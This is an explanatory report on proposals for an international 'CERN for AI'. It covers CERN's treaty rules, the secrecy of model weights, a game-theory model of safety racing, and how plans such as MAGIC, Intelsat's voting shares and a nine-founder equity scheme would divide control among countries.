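# International AI projects modelled on CERN: how they would be built, secured and shared

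## What a "CERN for AI" means

A "CERN for AI" is a proposed international organisation in which several countries would pool money, researchers and computers to work on artificial intelligence. The name comes from CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, a particle-physics laboratory in Geneva that European governments have run together since the 1950s. Since 2017, scientists, politicians and company heads have used the term for very different plans. Some plans are for a network that would lend computing power to climate and health researchers. Others are for a single laboratory, owned by many governments, that would build the world's most capable AI systems.

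### CERN and its convention

CERN's members are states bound by a treaty. Twelve governments signed the convention in Paris, subject to ratification, at a council session that ended on 1 July 1953, and CERN dates from 29 September 1954, according to *CERN 70*, Årrestad's talk for the laboratory's seventieth anniversary. The states pooled their money because particle physicists need accelerators, machines that bring particles close to the speed of light and smash them together, and no single European country would have paid for the largest ones. CERN's present machine, the Large Hadron Collider, is the most powerful in the world. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'* reports that the founders chose Switzerland for its neutrality and because scientists from everywhere could get there.

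CERN's admirers tend to value how it is organised as much as its physics. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* lists the features that Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories, credits for CERN's success: a treaty that gives the laboratory legitimacy, purely public funding that the treaty secures for decades, freedom from control by any company or single country, and a governing body to which every member sends one scientist and one political delegate. People think this model could work for AI because none of these features depends on particle physics.

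Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* is harder to apply to an AI project. It limits the laboratory to research of a "pure scientific and fundamental character" and sets two rules. CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", and its results "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". Both rules date from the founding, and appear with the same wording in the 1953 text in the British government's treaty series, FCDO (1960).

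*Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025), a collection of essays on civilian and military research, compares CERN's rule with that of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, Russia, which declares that others may use its results only for peaceful purposes. The difference that matters for AI is that CERN's rule binds only CERN, while Dubna's declaration concerns what readers do with the research, which a publisher has little power over. CERN does no military work itself, but it publishes everything, and armies are free to read its papers.

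### Weights, methods and compute

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is stored as a file of numbers called weights. To set the weights during training, a computer runs text or images through the model, measures how far the output is from the right answer, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats the process for weeks or months. Anyone who copies the finished file has the model. Some companies release the file for free as an "open-weight" model, which people can download and run on their own hardware. Others keep the file private and let customers use the model over the internet.

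*Compute* means the chips and running time used to train or run a model. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a single multiplication, and the size of a training run is measured by the total number of FLOP it uses. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues at a Brussels think tank, estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It also estimates that the largest training run of 2023 used roughly 10 billion times as many FLOP as the largest of 2010. Developers accept the expense because bigger models trained on more data have reliably been more capable.

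Besides money and chips, developers need algorithmic insights, which are the methods and design knowledge they use to train models. These include how to choose the data, how to design the network, and which settings keep a long training run from failing partway through. Some of this knowledge is recorded in code and documents, but much of it is in people's heads.

An AI project depends on model weights, algorithmic insights and compute. A thief who copies the weights can soon run the same model, and the developer may never notice because the original is still in place. Algorithmic insights are what the staff know about how to train models, and they take that knowledge home every evening. Compute is the hardware and the months of training done on it, and the FLOP count is the total number of arithmetic operations performed in that training.

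A *frontier model* is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Some writers define the frontier by size instead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) ties it to training runs larger than any that developers have yet carried out. Size is easier to measure than capability, but as methods improve, smaller training runs can produce equally capable models. Juijn and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in 2024. It seemed to perform about as well as the original GPT-4 and cost 100 to 200 times less to use. They concede that price is only a rough guide to efficiency, but any rule with a fixed FLOP threshold will miss more models of a given capability over time.

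### How the label spread

The idea of an international AI project predates the comparison with CERN. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed such a project in *Superintelligence* (2014), including the isolation he thought its researchers would need. The comparison with CERN entered public debate in 2017 at the AI for Good Global Summit, a United Nations meeting in Geneva. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) credits Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist then at New York University, with suggesting it there.

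Marcus proposed an international mission to teach machines to read, with the goal of making AI a public good. The proposal had little to do with racing anyone to build a powerful machine. TelecomTV's *Reality check* (2017) reproduces his remarks to the summit, where he said that strong AI was much further off than many people believed. In a *New York Times* essay that July, reprinted by Asharq Al-Awsat, he argued that the field had stalled because of how it was funded. University laboratories were too small, he wrote, because a machine that could really read would need to parse sentences, store knowledge and draw inferences, each a lifetime's work for one laboratory. Companies had the resources but spent them on advertising and content filters. He looked "with envy" at CERN, which had thousands of scientists and billions of dollars, while OpenAI, his example of the largest "open" AI effort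 of the day, had about 50 staff. Above all, he envied the way CERN's physicists "share their results with the world".

At the summit, Robert Opp of the World Food Programme asked who would pay for such an institution. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said it would not need immense spending on equipment, and Marcus agreed (Kenny, 2017, *Panellists At UN*). By 2024 Juijn and colleagues were arguing the reverse, that competing in large general-purpose models costs more than any single European government or company can invest. CERN was founded on the same argument, so on cost the analogy fits much better now than when Marcus first drew it.

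Europe took up the phrase quickly. CLAIRE's *CERN for AI*, a page from the confederation now called Cairne, describes the idea as a signature element of its programme since 2018 and lists 26 related documents. The list is an advocate's selection rather than a systematic count, but its dates suggest that interest came in two waves. Fifteen items, including India's national AI strategy, date from 2017 to 2020, and none from 2021 or 2022. The other eleven date from June to October 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, and include a letter to the *Financial Times* that dismissed the idea as rhetoric.

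AI safety writers took up the idea in the same period. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) listed a joint project for safety research among the international bodies that advanced AI might require. Its eleven authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In March 2024 the European Commission's scientific advisers proposed a "CERN for AI in Science", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Towards a European large scale initiative on artificial intelligence*. Later that year, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council modelled on CERN.

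Company heads also use the phrase. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause in development if every competitor agreed to one. He said he thought so, and described his old wish for "an international CERN equivalent for AI" in which the best researchers would take the last steps to AGI together. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work, though people disagree about how capable it must be.) New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the answer from Robert Wright's newsletter, and his admission that international cooperation is "a little bit tricky at the moment".

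### Four meanings

People use the label in so many ways that it means little without an explanation. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found numerous overlapping and competing descriptions and sorted them into five concepts. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects and identified four meanings. Those figures come second-hand from a reply to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The reply's author says it was written with Claude, an AI model, so the exact counts should be treated with some caution. The four meanings are easy to find in the proposals themselves.

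Some people want a "CERN for AI" to be a public counterweight to commercial laboratories. This is closest to what Marcus asked for, and it also fits CLAIRE's call for publicly owned and operated AI infrastructure.

A second group uses the term to mean an international institute that would test AI models and study their safety. Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada have set up national institutes for this work, but Chatham House, a London think tank, pointed out after the 2024 Seoul summit that no single global body coordinated it. By then, leading AI companies had joined the calls for coordination.

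In Brussels the phrase mostly means European computing capacity. In Paris in February 2025, von der Leyen announced money for very large data centres and said, "We want to replicate the success of CERN in Geneva." Switzerland, which hosts CERN, is outside the EU, and a Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the reference to CERN was symbolic and gave the Swiss no role. Science|Business reported a complaint that the Commission was playing with words, because its plans lacked the features that made CERN work. Switzerland has its own computing project with the same nickname, the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN). ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes ICAIN as a decentralised scheme for sharing chips, data and talent on projects in climate, agriculture, health and humanitarian aid.

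The remaining meaning, and the only one the following sections cover, is a joint effort to build frontier models. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes it most plainly, as an international megaproject that would "centralise frontier model training runs in one facility". Countries would also have to agree to verifiable rules on safe computing before amassing large numbers of chips. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, likewise wants to merge the existing frontier efforts into a single secure, safe and transparent project. He was at OpenAI when he co-wrote the 2023 paper with Ho.

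In this report, a *joint project* is an AI development effort that several national governments sponsor and oversee. An *exclusive project* is a joint project whose members also agree that nobody else may train models above a set size. The two differ greatly in practice. Juijn and colleagues want Europe to build its own frontier models in competition with the American companies, while Brundage and the Future of Life Institute want to combine the leading companies in one project. The LessWrong post argues that a new laboratory would start two or three generations behind and do little for safety, and that a merger of all the leading companies would help but is very unlikely to happen.

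### Why a frontier project could not be open like CERN

If the members of a joint project adopted CERN's Article II word for word, they would almost immediately breach its ban on work for military requirements. Frontier models are general-purpose, so a system that drafts reports and writes software can also help someone break into a network, whatever its builders intended. Juijn and colleagues warn that criminals or hostile states could misuse advanced models to create chemical or biological threats. They also say their proposed "CERN for AI" would improve responses to threats in areas such as cyberwarfare, which is military work on any ordinary reading.

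Applying CERN's publication rule to an AI project would do even more damage. CERN's particle measurements don't give governments weapons or companies products, so its members lose nothing when rivals read them. CERN's expensive asset is also a ring of magnets under the Franco-Swiss border, which can't be copied like a file. Members of an AI project would spend billions on a training run to produce model weights, a file that any well-equipped data centre could run. Publishing the weights would give the finished model to everyone, including the people the members most want to keep it from, and nobody could take it back. Publishing the methods would have slower effects but would still save a competitor years of trial and error.

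In October 2026 CERN agreed with the French company Mistral to develop Flare, an AI model that will learn from billions of simulated particle collisions. CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* quotes CERN's chief information officer on capabilities that "can serve the whole physics community and be shared". CERN can promise this because a model that reconstructs particle tracks is of little use to anyone who wants to do harm. A general-purpose frontier model is harder to share openly because its capabilities could help such people.

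Supporters of a joint project mostly accept this. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind Juijn and colleagues' report, has since argued that dual-use research, which has both civilian and military applications, calls for strict security and different levels of access for different people. The report itself recommends openness "where responsible" and security "where necessary". That is sensible, but it leaves open who decides when each applies. The project could often publish safety research and test results, but not always, because a good account of how a model fails can also show people how to make it fail. Hassabis would like philosophers, social scientists and economists to take part as well as engineers, but each additional person with access might leak information.

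Secrecy would also make a joint AI project harder to belong to than CERN, whose members never have to bargain over who may see the results because they are open to everyone, including countries that pay nothing. In a secret project, the model weights would be stored on some member's territory, and the people who knew the methods would be citizens of particular countries. A small member that had paid its share would need some assurance, beyond the host's good faith, that it would be able to use what it had helped to build.

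## Deciding what the project is for

The founders of a joint project would have to agree on its purpose before they chose members or a site, because the purpose determines how much the project would have worth stealing. A project that studies the safety of other people's models needs only a few locked rooms, but one that holds the only advanced AI in the world would need protection on the scale of a nuclear weapons programme. Brundage thinks the design choices behind a "CERN for AI" lead to such different outcomes that he isn't sure he wants to keep using the term.

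### Safety research, a new competitor or a monopoly

Ho and colleagues proposed an AI Safety Project for shared safety research. It would have its own chips and engineers, and would recruit leading researchers to work out how to make advanced AI reliable and hard to misuse. It would not need to train frontier models, because AI companies would give it access to theirs under negotiated agreements. Chatham House sees the same role for an international body, which could compare the safety and biases of many companies' models in a way that no single laboratory can.

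Companies have an obvious reason to refuse access to their models, because a researcher could copy a model's weights, train an imitation on its answers, or work out how the company built it. Ho and colleagues propose giving researchers only the access their work requires. People who design tests for dangerous behaviour can do much of their job by sending a model questions over the internet. People who study a model's inner workings need the weights, but they can often use an older model that matters less if it leaks. Ho and colleagues also worry that the project would draw safety researchers away from the companies, which have the systems that most need their attention. They suggest that researchers could hold posts in both places.

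A second group of proposals would add a frontier developer to the existing ones. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) makes the case on behalf of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that have AI industries of their own but can't keep up alone. It puts the computing power of the United States in October 2025 at the equivalent of about 1,079,000 H100s (a type of Nvidia chip), China's at 231,000, and that of the other six G7 members at 79,000 combined. Bridge powers want a developer they control, and safety is only part of the reason.

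Such a project would have to guard its weights and methods from the first day of training, though it would be a less tempting target than the American companies if it were well behind them. Ho and colleagues describe a related body, the Frontier AI Collaborative, which would acquire or develop advanced AI and distribute it to countries that could not otherwise get it. This would be awkward because the Collaborative would have to share the benefits of a general-purpose model without giving away the model itself. Ho and colleagues suggest that it may have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends.

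Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a fully exclusive project in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban all training runs elsewhere above a set size. The suggested limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of Juijn and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4, so the ban would have covered the leading model of 2023. Cloud-computing companies already track the size of their customers' training runs, and governments would require them to block any above the limit.

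MAGIC would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4 and redesign them so that researchers could understand them and predict their limits. It would move on to more capable models only after proving the redesigned ones safe. If it couldn't, it would stop building and wait. Its early products would be narrow scientific tools, such as those for medical research, which it could share with all members at almost no cost.

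A monopoly makes theft far more damaging. When several companies have models of similar strength, a thief who takes one set of weights gains something that others already have. A thief who took MAGIC's weights would end the monopoly that justified the project. Even MAGIC's safety research could be dangerous. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to look for ways of getting the same capability from smaller models, and anyone who learned such a method could use it to make the largest available models much more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose vetting research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

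They also admit that a broad membership conflicts with security, and suggest letting many countries join the ban while few take part in the most advanced research. This would probably be the hardest clause to get countries to accept, because most members would give up the right to build advanced AI and have none of their own people involved in building it.

### The argument from racing

The main argument for a monopoly is that competitors neglect safety to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents this argument as a simple mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score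 wins. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's precautions. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, but at full enmity (e = 1) it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

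Suppose two teams at full enmity know each other's capabilities, which are 1.4 and 1.1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 1.4 minus 0.5, or 0.9. The other team can then win with a safety level just under 0.2. That gives it only about a 20% chance of success, but it gains nothing if the leader wins, so it takes the risk. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.3, which raises its score to 1.1. The other team would then have to abandon all precautions just to draw level. The leader wins with a safety level equal to its lead, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

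In the paper's model, when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at one half, the same lead of 0.3 would allow a safety level of 0.6, because the weaker team now gains something from the leader's success and has less reason to take risks.

Armstrong and colleagues also derive the overall chance of disaster for any number of teams. With full enmity and a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give these figures:

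| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. If every team's capability is known, the best two teams tend to be closer in capability in a larger field, so the leader has less room for precautions. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

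The paper's stranger result is that teams are always safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A leader that knows a rival is close cuts precautions out of fear. This is awkward for an international agreement, whose members will want to know what the others are doing. But the paper adds that open information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill counts for little, and that secrecy can undermine the trust teams need before they will agree to anything.

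Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most useful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. An exclusive project is the extreme case, a single team with no rival to fear. A new competitor has the opposite effect, but the model probably exaggerates the harm because in it every team has the same chance of being the strongest. A real newcomer might start so far behind that the leaders ignored it. Shared safety research could help by reducing how much precautions slow a team down. In the formulas, this has the same effect as raising μ, which lowers the risk unless it is already zero.

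Who merges matters as much as how many merge. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want the two main rivals to back one laboratory together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* focuses on a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. This coalition would be easier to assemble, but its members already get on fairly well, and the race between the two most hostile sides would continue.

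### Whether safety only slows a team down

All of this depends on the minus sign in c − s. Katja Grace questioned it in *Superintelligence 28*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, which describes precautions as a penalty on a team's performance. She wrote that if they were only a penalty, nobody would take any, with or without a race, but the winner has to live in the world it has won and so has good reason to take some. She is right about the book's wording, but the 2013 paper already allows for this, because a winning team's expected payoff is its safety level. Her point is still a useful correction to the idea that racing must eliminate precautions, since in the two-team example it lowers the safety level only to 0.3.

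Brundage raised a stronger objection in the same post. He doubted that safety and capability conflict at all. Customers may prefer careful companies, and many researchers care about safety for its own sake. If useful AI turns out to be AI that works closely with people for long periods, a team might have to make its system safe to make it useful. He also thought that a highly secretive international project made less sense if AI developed slowly, in many small steps.

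A commenter replied that planners should worry about the situations in which the market doesn't reward safety, because the others need no intervention. The market seems to reward some precautions and not others. A company gains customers when its model follows instructions reliably, but not when it holds back a finished model for six months of testing or decides not to build one. MAGIC exists to make these last two precautions possible. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that their safer designs would carry a "safety tax" and lose to less careful ones in open competition, so they want to ban that competition.

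### National projects, companies and treaties

A single government could also try to reduce the number of teams. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. One country can act without waiting for a treaty and can restrict hiring to its own citizens. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's view that companies need government help to stop theft by foreign states, and explains how an American project could obtain a monopoly at home without nationalising any company. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies, and if the project took the necessary chips, nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether the courts and Congress would allow this is disputed.

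The objection to a national project is that the race with other countries would continue and probably get worse. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, called the commission's plan a "suicide race". In the 2013 model's terms, a national project would merge the American teams but increase the enmity between the merged team and the Chinese one.

"Manhattan Project" has become almost as loose a label as "CERN for AI". It can mean a secret race to AGI, but the White House also used the comparison for the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up science with AI, Science|Business reports in *As Trump launches the Genesis Mission, experts ask*.

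*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, weighs the advantages and disadvantages of a joint laboratory against those of a domestic "AGI Manhattan Project", according to a summary by the news site PYMNTS. For the joint laboratory's working rules, the paper looks to Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous viruses. This precedent suggests that the joint laboratory's purpose is to study something dangerous without letting it out, whereas the Manhattan Project's was to make a weapon before an enemy did. An earlier CIGI discussion paper, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, is close to MAGIC in that it would permit very high-risk AI work only inside an international laboratory.

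Governments could instead leave development to companies and regulate them heavily. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that the United States already does this with weapons. Lockheed Martin and Boeing are privately owned, but the government decides which of their staff may see classified information, limits what they may share with foreigners, and can require them to fill its orders first. This approach needs no new institution, but the companies would keep racing each other, and AI changes much faster than regulators write rules.

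Bostrom wants to keep the AI companies but spread their ownership across countries. In his example, a single "AGI Corp" sells shares to people, pension funds and governments worldwide, including America's rivals, with a cap of perhaps 20% for any one country. The American government regulates the company and promises not to seize it. To make that promise believable, the company could place some data centres abroad and design its American ones to stop running unless they receive regular coded messages from a group of foreign governments. Rivals who own part of the winning company have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. The plan also works with several companies, and Bostrom doesn't choose between the two versions.

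He argues that this would be fairer than an American national project, which would exclude the 95.8% of the world's population who are not American. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same share and approaches 1 when one person has everything. He puts world share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92 and an American national project at 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake. The comparison works for profits but less well for control, because some shares in his example carry a thousand times as many votes as others, and founders might hold the shares with more votes.

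Bostrom also sees serious problems with a "CERN for AGI". It would need huge sums from governments and a new kind of organisation, and might take a long time to set up. Its staff would come from many countries, and some might have diplomatic protection, which would make espionage very hard to prevent. He grants that it could be fairer than a national project and more acceptable to the great powers. China might be more willing to give up its own efforts for a body like Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite consortium, than for an American company. He thinks China is very unlikely to do either, and adds that if it ever did become willing to stop, it might accept his plan too.

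States could also leave ownership as it is, agree on red lines (things that nobody may build), and set up an inspectorate to check compliance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* considers such an agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), alongside national regulation, a non-proliferation treaty and an allied partnership, and shows how controlling chips could support all four. Ho and colleagues describe a range of inspection, from countries reporting on themselves to inspectors visiting large data centres. They warn that states may fear that others will cheat undetected or that inspectors will take secrets, and note that negotiators failed to agree on verification for the Biological Weapons Convention. Still, an inspectorate has one clear advantage over a joint project, because it doesn't gather the most valuable weights and the best researchers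 in one place for spies to target.

### The charge of distraction

In 2026, critics rejected the whole idea of a CERN for AI. They argued that a laboratory trying to catch up with the leading companies would do little for safety, and that those companies were very unlikely to merge. They wanted governments to agree on red lines first and build an inspectorate afterwards, much as the European Union passed its AI Act before fixing every technical threshold. They believed that AI safety mostly lacked enforcement and political will, which more research would not supply.

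The racing model gives the objection some support, since a newcomer either adds to the race or is too far behind to affect it. Supporters of a new European or middle-power laboratory can fairly answer that safety was never their only aim, because they also want to avoid depending on American and Chinese companies. A laboratory in third place might make that possible.

A better reply is that countries need a reason to accept red lines. Ho and colleagues suggest that a joint project could reward states for joining the inspectorate's regime, by offering its technology only to those that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. The CIGI discussion paper combines the two differently, by proposing to ban the riskiest work everywhere except in a joint laboratory. Neither reply makes a merger of the leading companies more likely. Hausenloy and colleagues don't claim that one is likely,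 and they say they have not addressed whether a ban is politically feasible. The critics would welcome a pause together with a merger if anyone seriously offered one, so the two sides disagree mostly about what to ask for first.

Company leaders have asked for less than a merger. At the India AI Impact Summit, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis called for an international body like the IAEA, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for red lines with enforcement. Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published in September 2026, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and that Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg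 of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

None of the three steps, as ANI reported them, would require a company to give up its models or hand control to a group of governments. Coordination on speed comes closest to the suggestion by Armstrong and colleagues that teams might agree to take more care than competition allows. It would leave the same number of teams in the race, and each could speed up again if the agreement failed. The joint project Hassabis wished for at Davos would go further.

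## Choosing the members and sharing out the votes

A new member of a joint AI project brings money, and perhaps chips or researchers, and stops being a possible rival. But it also brings its own politics, adds its citizens to the staff, and will want a say in what the project does. Advocates have proposed three kinds of membership: the United States with its allies, mid-sized powers without the United States or China, and a group that includes both the United States and China.

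### The United States and its allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, describes a partnership between the American government and allied liberal democracies such as Britain, EU members, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. Companies would also take part, including Nvidia, OpenAI and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of the most advanced chips.

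Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter programme is a better model than CERN. Lockheed Martin builds the aircraft with subcontractors from several allied countries, and each country belongs to one of three tiers. A country's tier reflects how much it pays, how much of the technology it receives and how soon it gets access. The United States keeps first access to the most advanced capabilities.

He doubts that the allies would get votes. He considers unanimity, one vote per country, and the International Monetary Fund's method, which gives extra votes to countries that pay more. Washington might be deadlocked or outvoted under any of these, so he expects it to consult its partners and then decide for itself. The allies' protection would be their freedom to leave. If enough of them took their money and chip factories elsewhere, the project would suffer, so Washington would have to keep most of them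 reasonably content.

This protection probably weakens as the project succeeds. An ally can threaten to withhold chipmaking machines while the data centres are being built, but has much less to withhold once they are running and the model exists. Britain and Canada had a similar experience in the 1940s. They gave the Manhattan Project their research and some of their scientists, but Belfield notes that the United States kept them out of its decisions and denied them the bomb after the war.

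The United States would gain money and resources it lacks at home. It might also frighten its rivals less, because a president would find it hard to secretly plan a surprise attack using a project that several governments and companies were watching. Belfield ranks three options on seven qualities: the partnership, an American national project, and leaving AI to companies. He puts the partnership first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second to the national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and he doesn't claim they settle the debate.

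Close allies at least have a security record, because the United States already shares sensitive intelligence with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand through the Five Eyes alliance. An all-American Manhattan Project would still have leaked. Critics of foreign participation can point to Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the project's most important Soviet spy, who was a British citizen, but several of the other atomic spies were American.

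### How Intelsat divided its votes

The United States has sometimes offered its partners more than consultation. The best precedent is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its history in detail.

In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. They suggested the moon landing and a worldwide satellite network. The United States led in communications satellites and could have built the network alone. It wanted partners because it hoped to win over developing countries, and imposing a system on them would have undermined that goal. It also wanted to get ahead of AT&T, the American telephone giant, which was planning a network that would mostly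 have served rich countries. And it needed foreign governments to build ground stations, or let Americans build them, before anyone in their countries could use the satellites.

In August 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to work with other nations on the satellite network. American officials kept the negotiations small and avoided the United Nations, because they feared the Soviet Union would stall there and expected developing countries to ask for one vote each. Two years later the United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements.

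Each member's votes depended on its use of the network, which the negotiators first estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long domestic calls, such as those between Hawaii and the mainland, which raised the American figure. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes. Its share would fall as more countries joined, but the agreements guaranteed it at least 50.5%.

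It could therefore win any ordinary vote alone. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5 percentage points from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 points between them, so the Americans had to win over some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed after 60 days. The Europeans could delay a launch for two months, but they couldn't stop it if Canada, Japan and Australia sided with Washington. In practice, the members settled most questions unanimously.

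Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969. That year the members began negotiating the permanent agreements that the United States had promised them in 1964. The agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the network, and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979. American officials had expected to lose influence, and they accepted this because they cared most about the early decisions, especially which type of satellite to build, which they had made while the United States held a majority of the votes.

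### Where satellites are a poor guide

In the 1964 Intelsat negotiations, both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could accept poor terms for a few years and bargain from a stronger position later. Partners in an AI project might instead lose bargaining power over time. If AI systems start doing much of the research that improves AI, the country that controls the best system could pull further ahead, and a promise to renegotiate would help its partners less every year. Forethought accepts that the United States may be less willing to make the kind of trade it made in Intelsat if its dominance is growing.

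An AI project would also need more secrecy than Intelsat, whose members had free access to all its inventions and technical data. An AI project that copied this rule would give every member its algorithmic insights, and with them much of what a country needs to build a rival. Intelsat's members could share so freely partly because armed forces set up separate, classified satellite systems and left Intelsat to carry telephone calls and television. Even so, American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information from the military systems. The military and civilian uses of a general-purpose AI model can't be separated so neatly. Forethought suggests a small group of founders with full access to the technology and a larger outer group with less.

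Extra members also made Intelsat more useful, because its telephone network reached more countries. Extra members of an AI project make its model more capable only if they bring money, chips or talented people, and each one adds to the risk of a leak.

In one respect, the allies are in a stronger position than they were with Intelsat. The United States needed no foreign technology for its satellites, and European governments that considered threatening to build a rival network realised they couldn't. For AI, the United States depends on TSMC and on ASML, the Dutch company that supplies essential chipmaking machines. This leverage should get the allies better terms, but negotiations might take longer if they hold out for them. Forethought believes Intelsat's negotiators finished quickly partly because the Europeans were so weak.

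### Nine founders and 100 points of equity

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, published a plan modelled on Intelsat in January 2026. Its nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries and four others that are important to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan is more important to that supply chain than any of the four, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. China and Taiwan could both join later as ordinary members. Belfield instead wants to include Taiwan and exclude China.

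Members would own the project in proportion to what they invested. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders a combined 15%. Another 23% would go on sale in stages to companies and other countries. The last 10% would be free to countries "in good standing", meaning those that don't attack the members or train frontier models without permission. Half of this reserve would be split equally among those countries and half by population.

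MacAskill concedes that his founders are unrepresentative and that the arrangement is unjust to most of the world. For example, India has a little under a fifth of the world's people and would receive about 0.9 points from the reserve, while the eight smaller founders would average almost 1.9 each. India would also have access to the project's models and could trade in AI products, but countries that lost their good standing would lose all of this.

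Votes would be allocated in proportion to equity, except that companies would have no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, whether to publish its weights, and which values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The reasoning, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is that most of the benefits of an international project can come from giving other countries real influence over a few decisions and leaving the daily running to the United States.

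Their influence would depend on who buys the 23 points. MacAskill doesn't make clear whether the reserved 10 would carry votes, so there are four possible cases.

| Equity that carries votes | United States alone | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| All except the reserved 10 | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| All except the 23 for sale, if companies buy them | 67.5% | 87.0% |
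| Only the founders' 67 points | 77.6% | 100% |

If all the equity carries votes, the United States and the other founders can barely reach two-thirds together. The United States needs almost all of the other founders' 15 points, or some votes from outside the group. If companies buy all 23 points, only 77 points carry votes. The United States then holds 52 of those 77, which is more than two-thirds, so it doesn't need any other member's votes.

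The United States has two-thirds of the votes by itself whenever the voting equity comes to 78 points or fewer. That would happen if companies bought 22 of the 23 points for sale, or only 12 if the reserved points don't vote either. Because the 23 points go on sale in stages, the United States would presumably have its two-thirds on the first day, before anyone had bought a share. The early decisions, which mattered most to the Americans in Intelsat, would come in this period.

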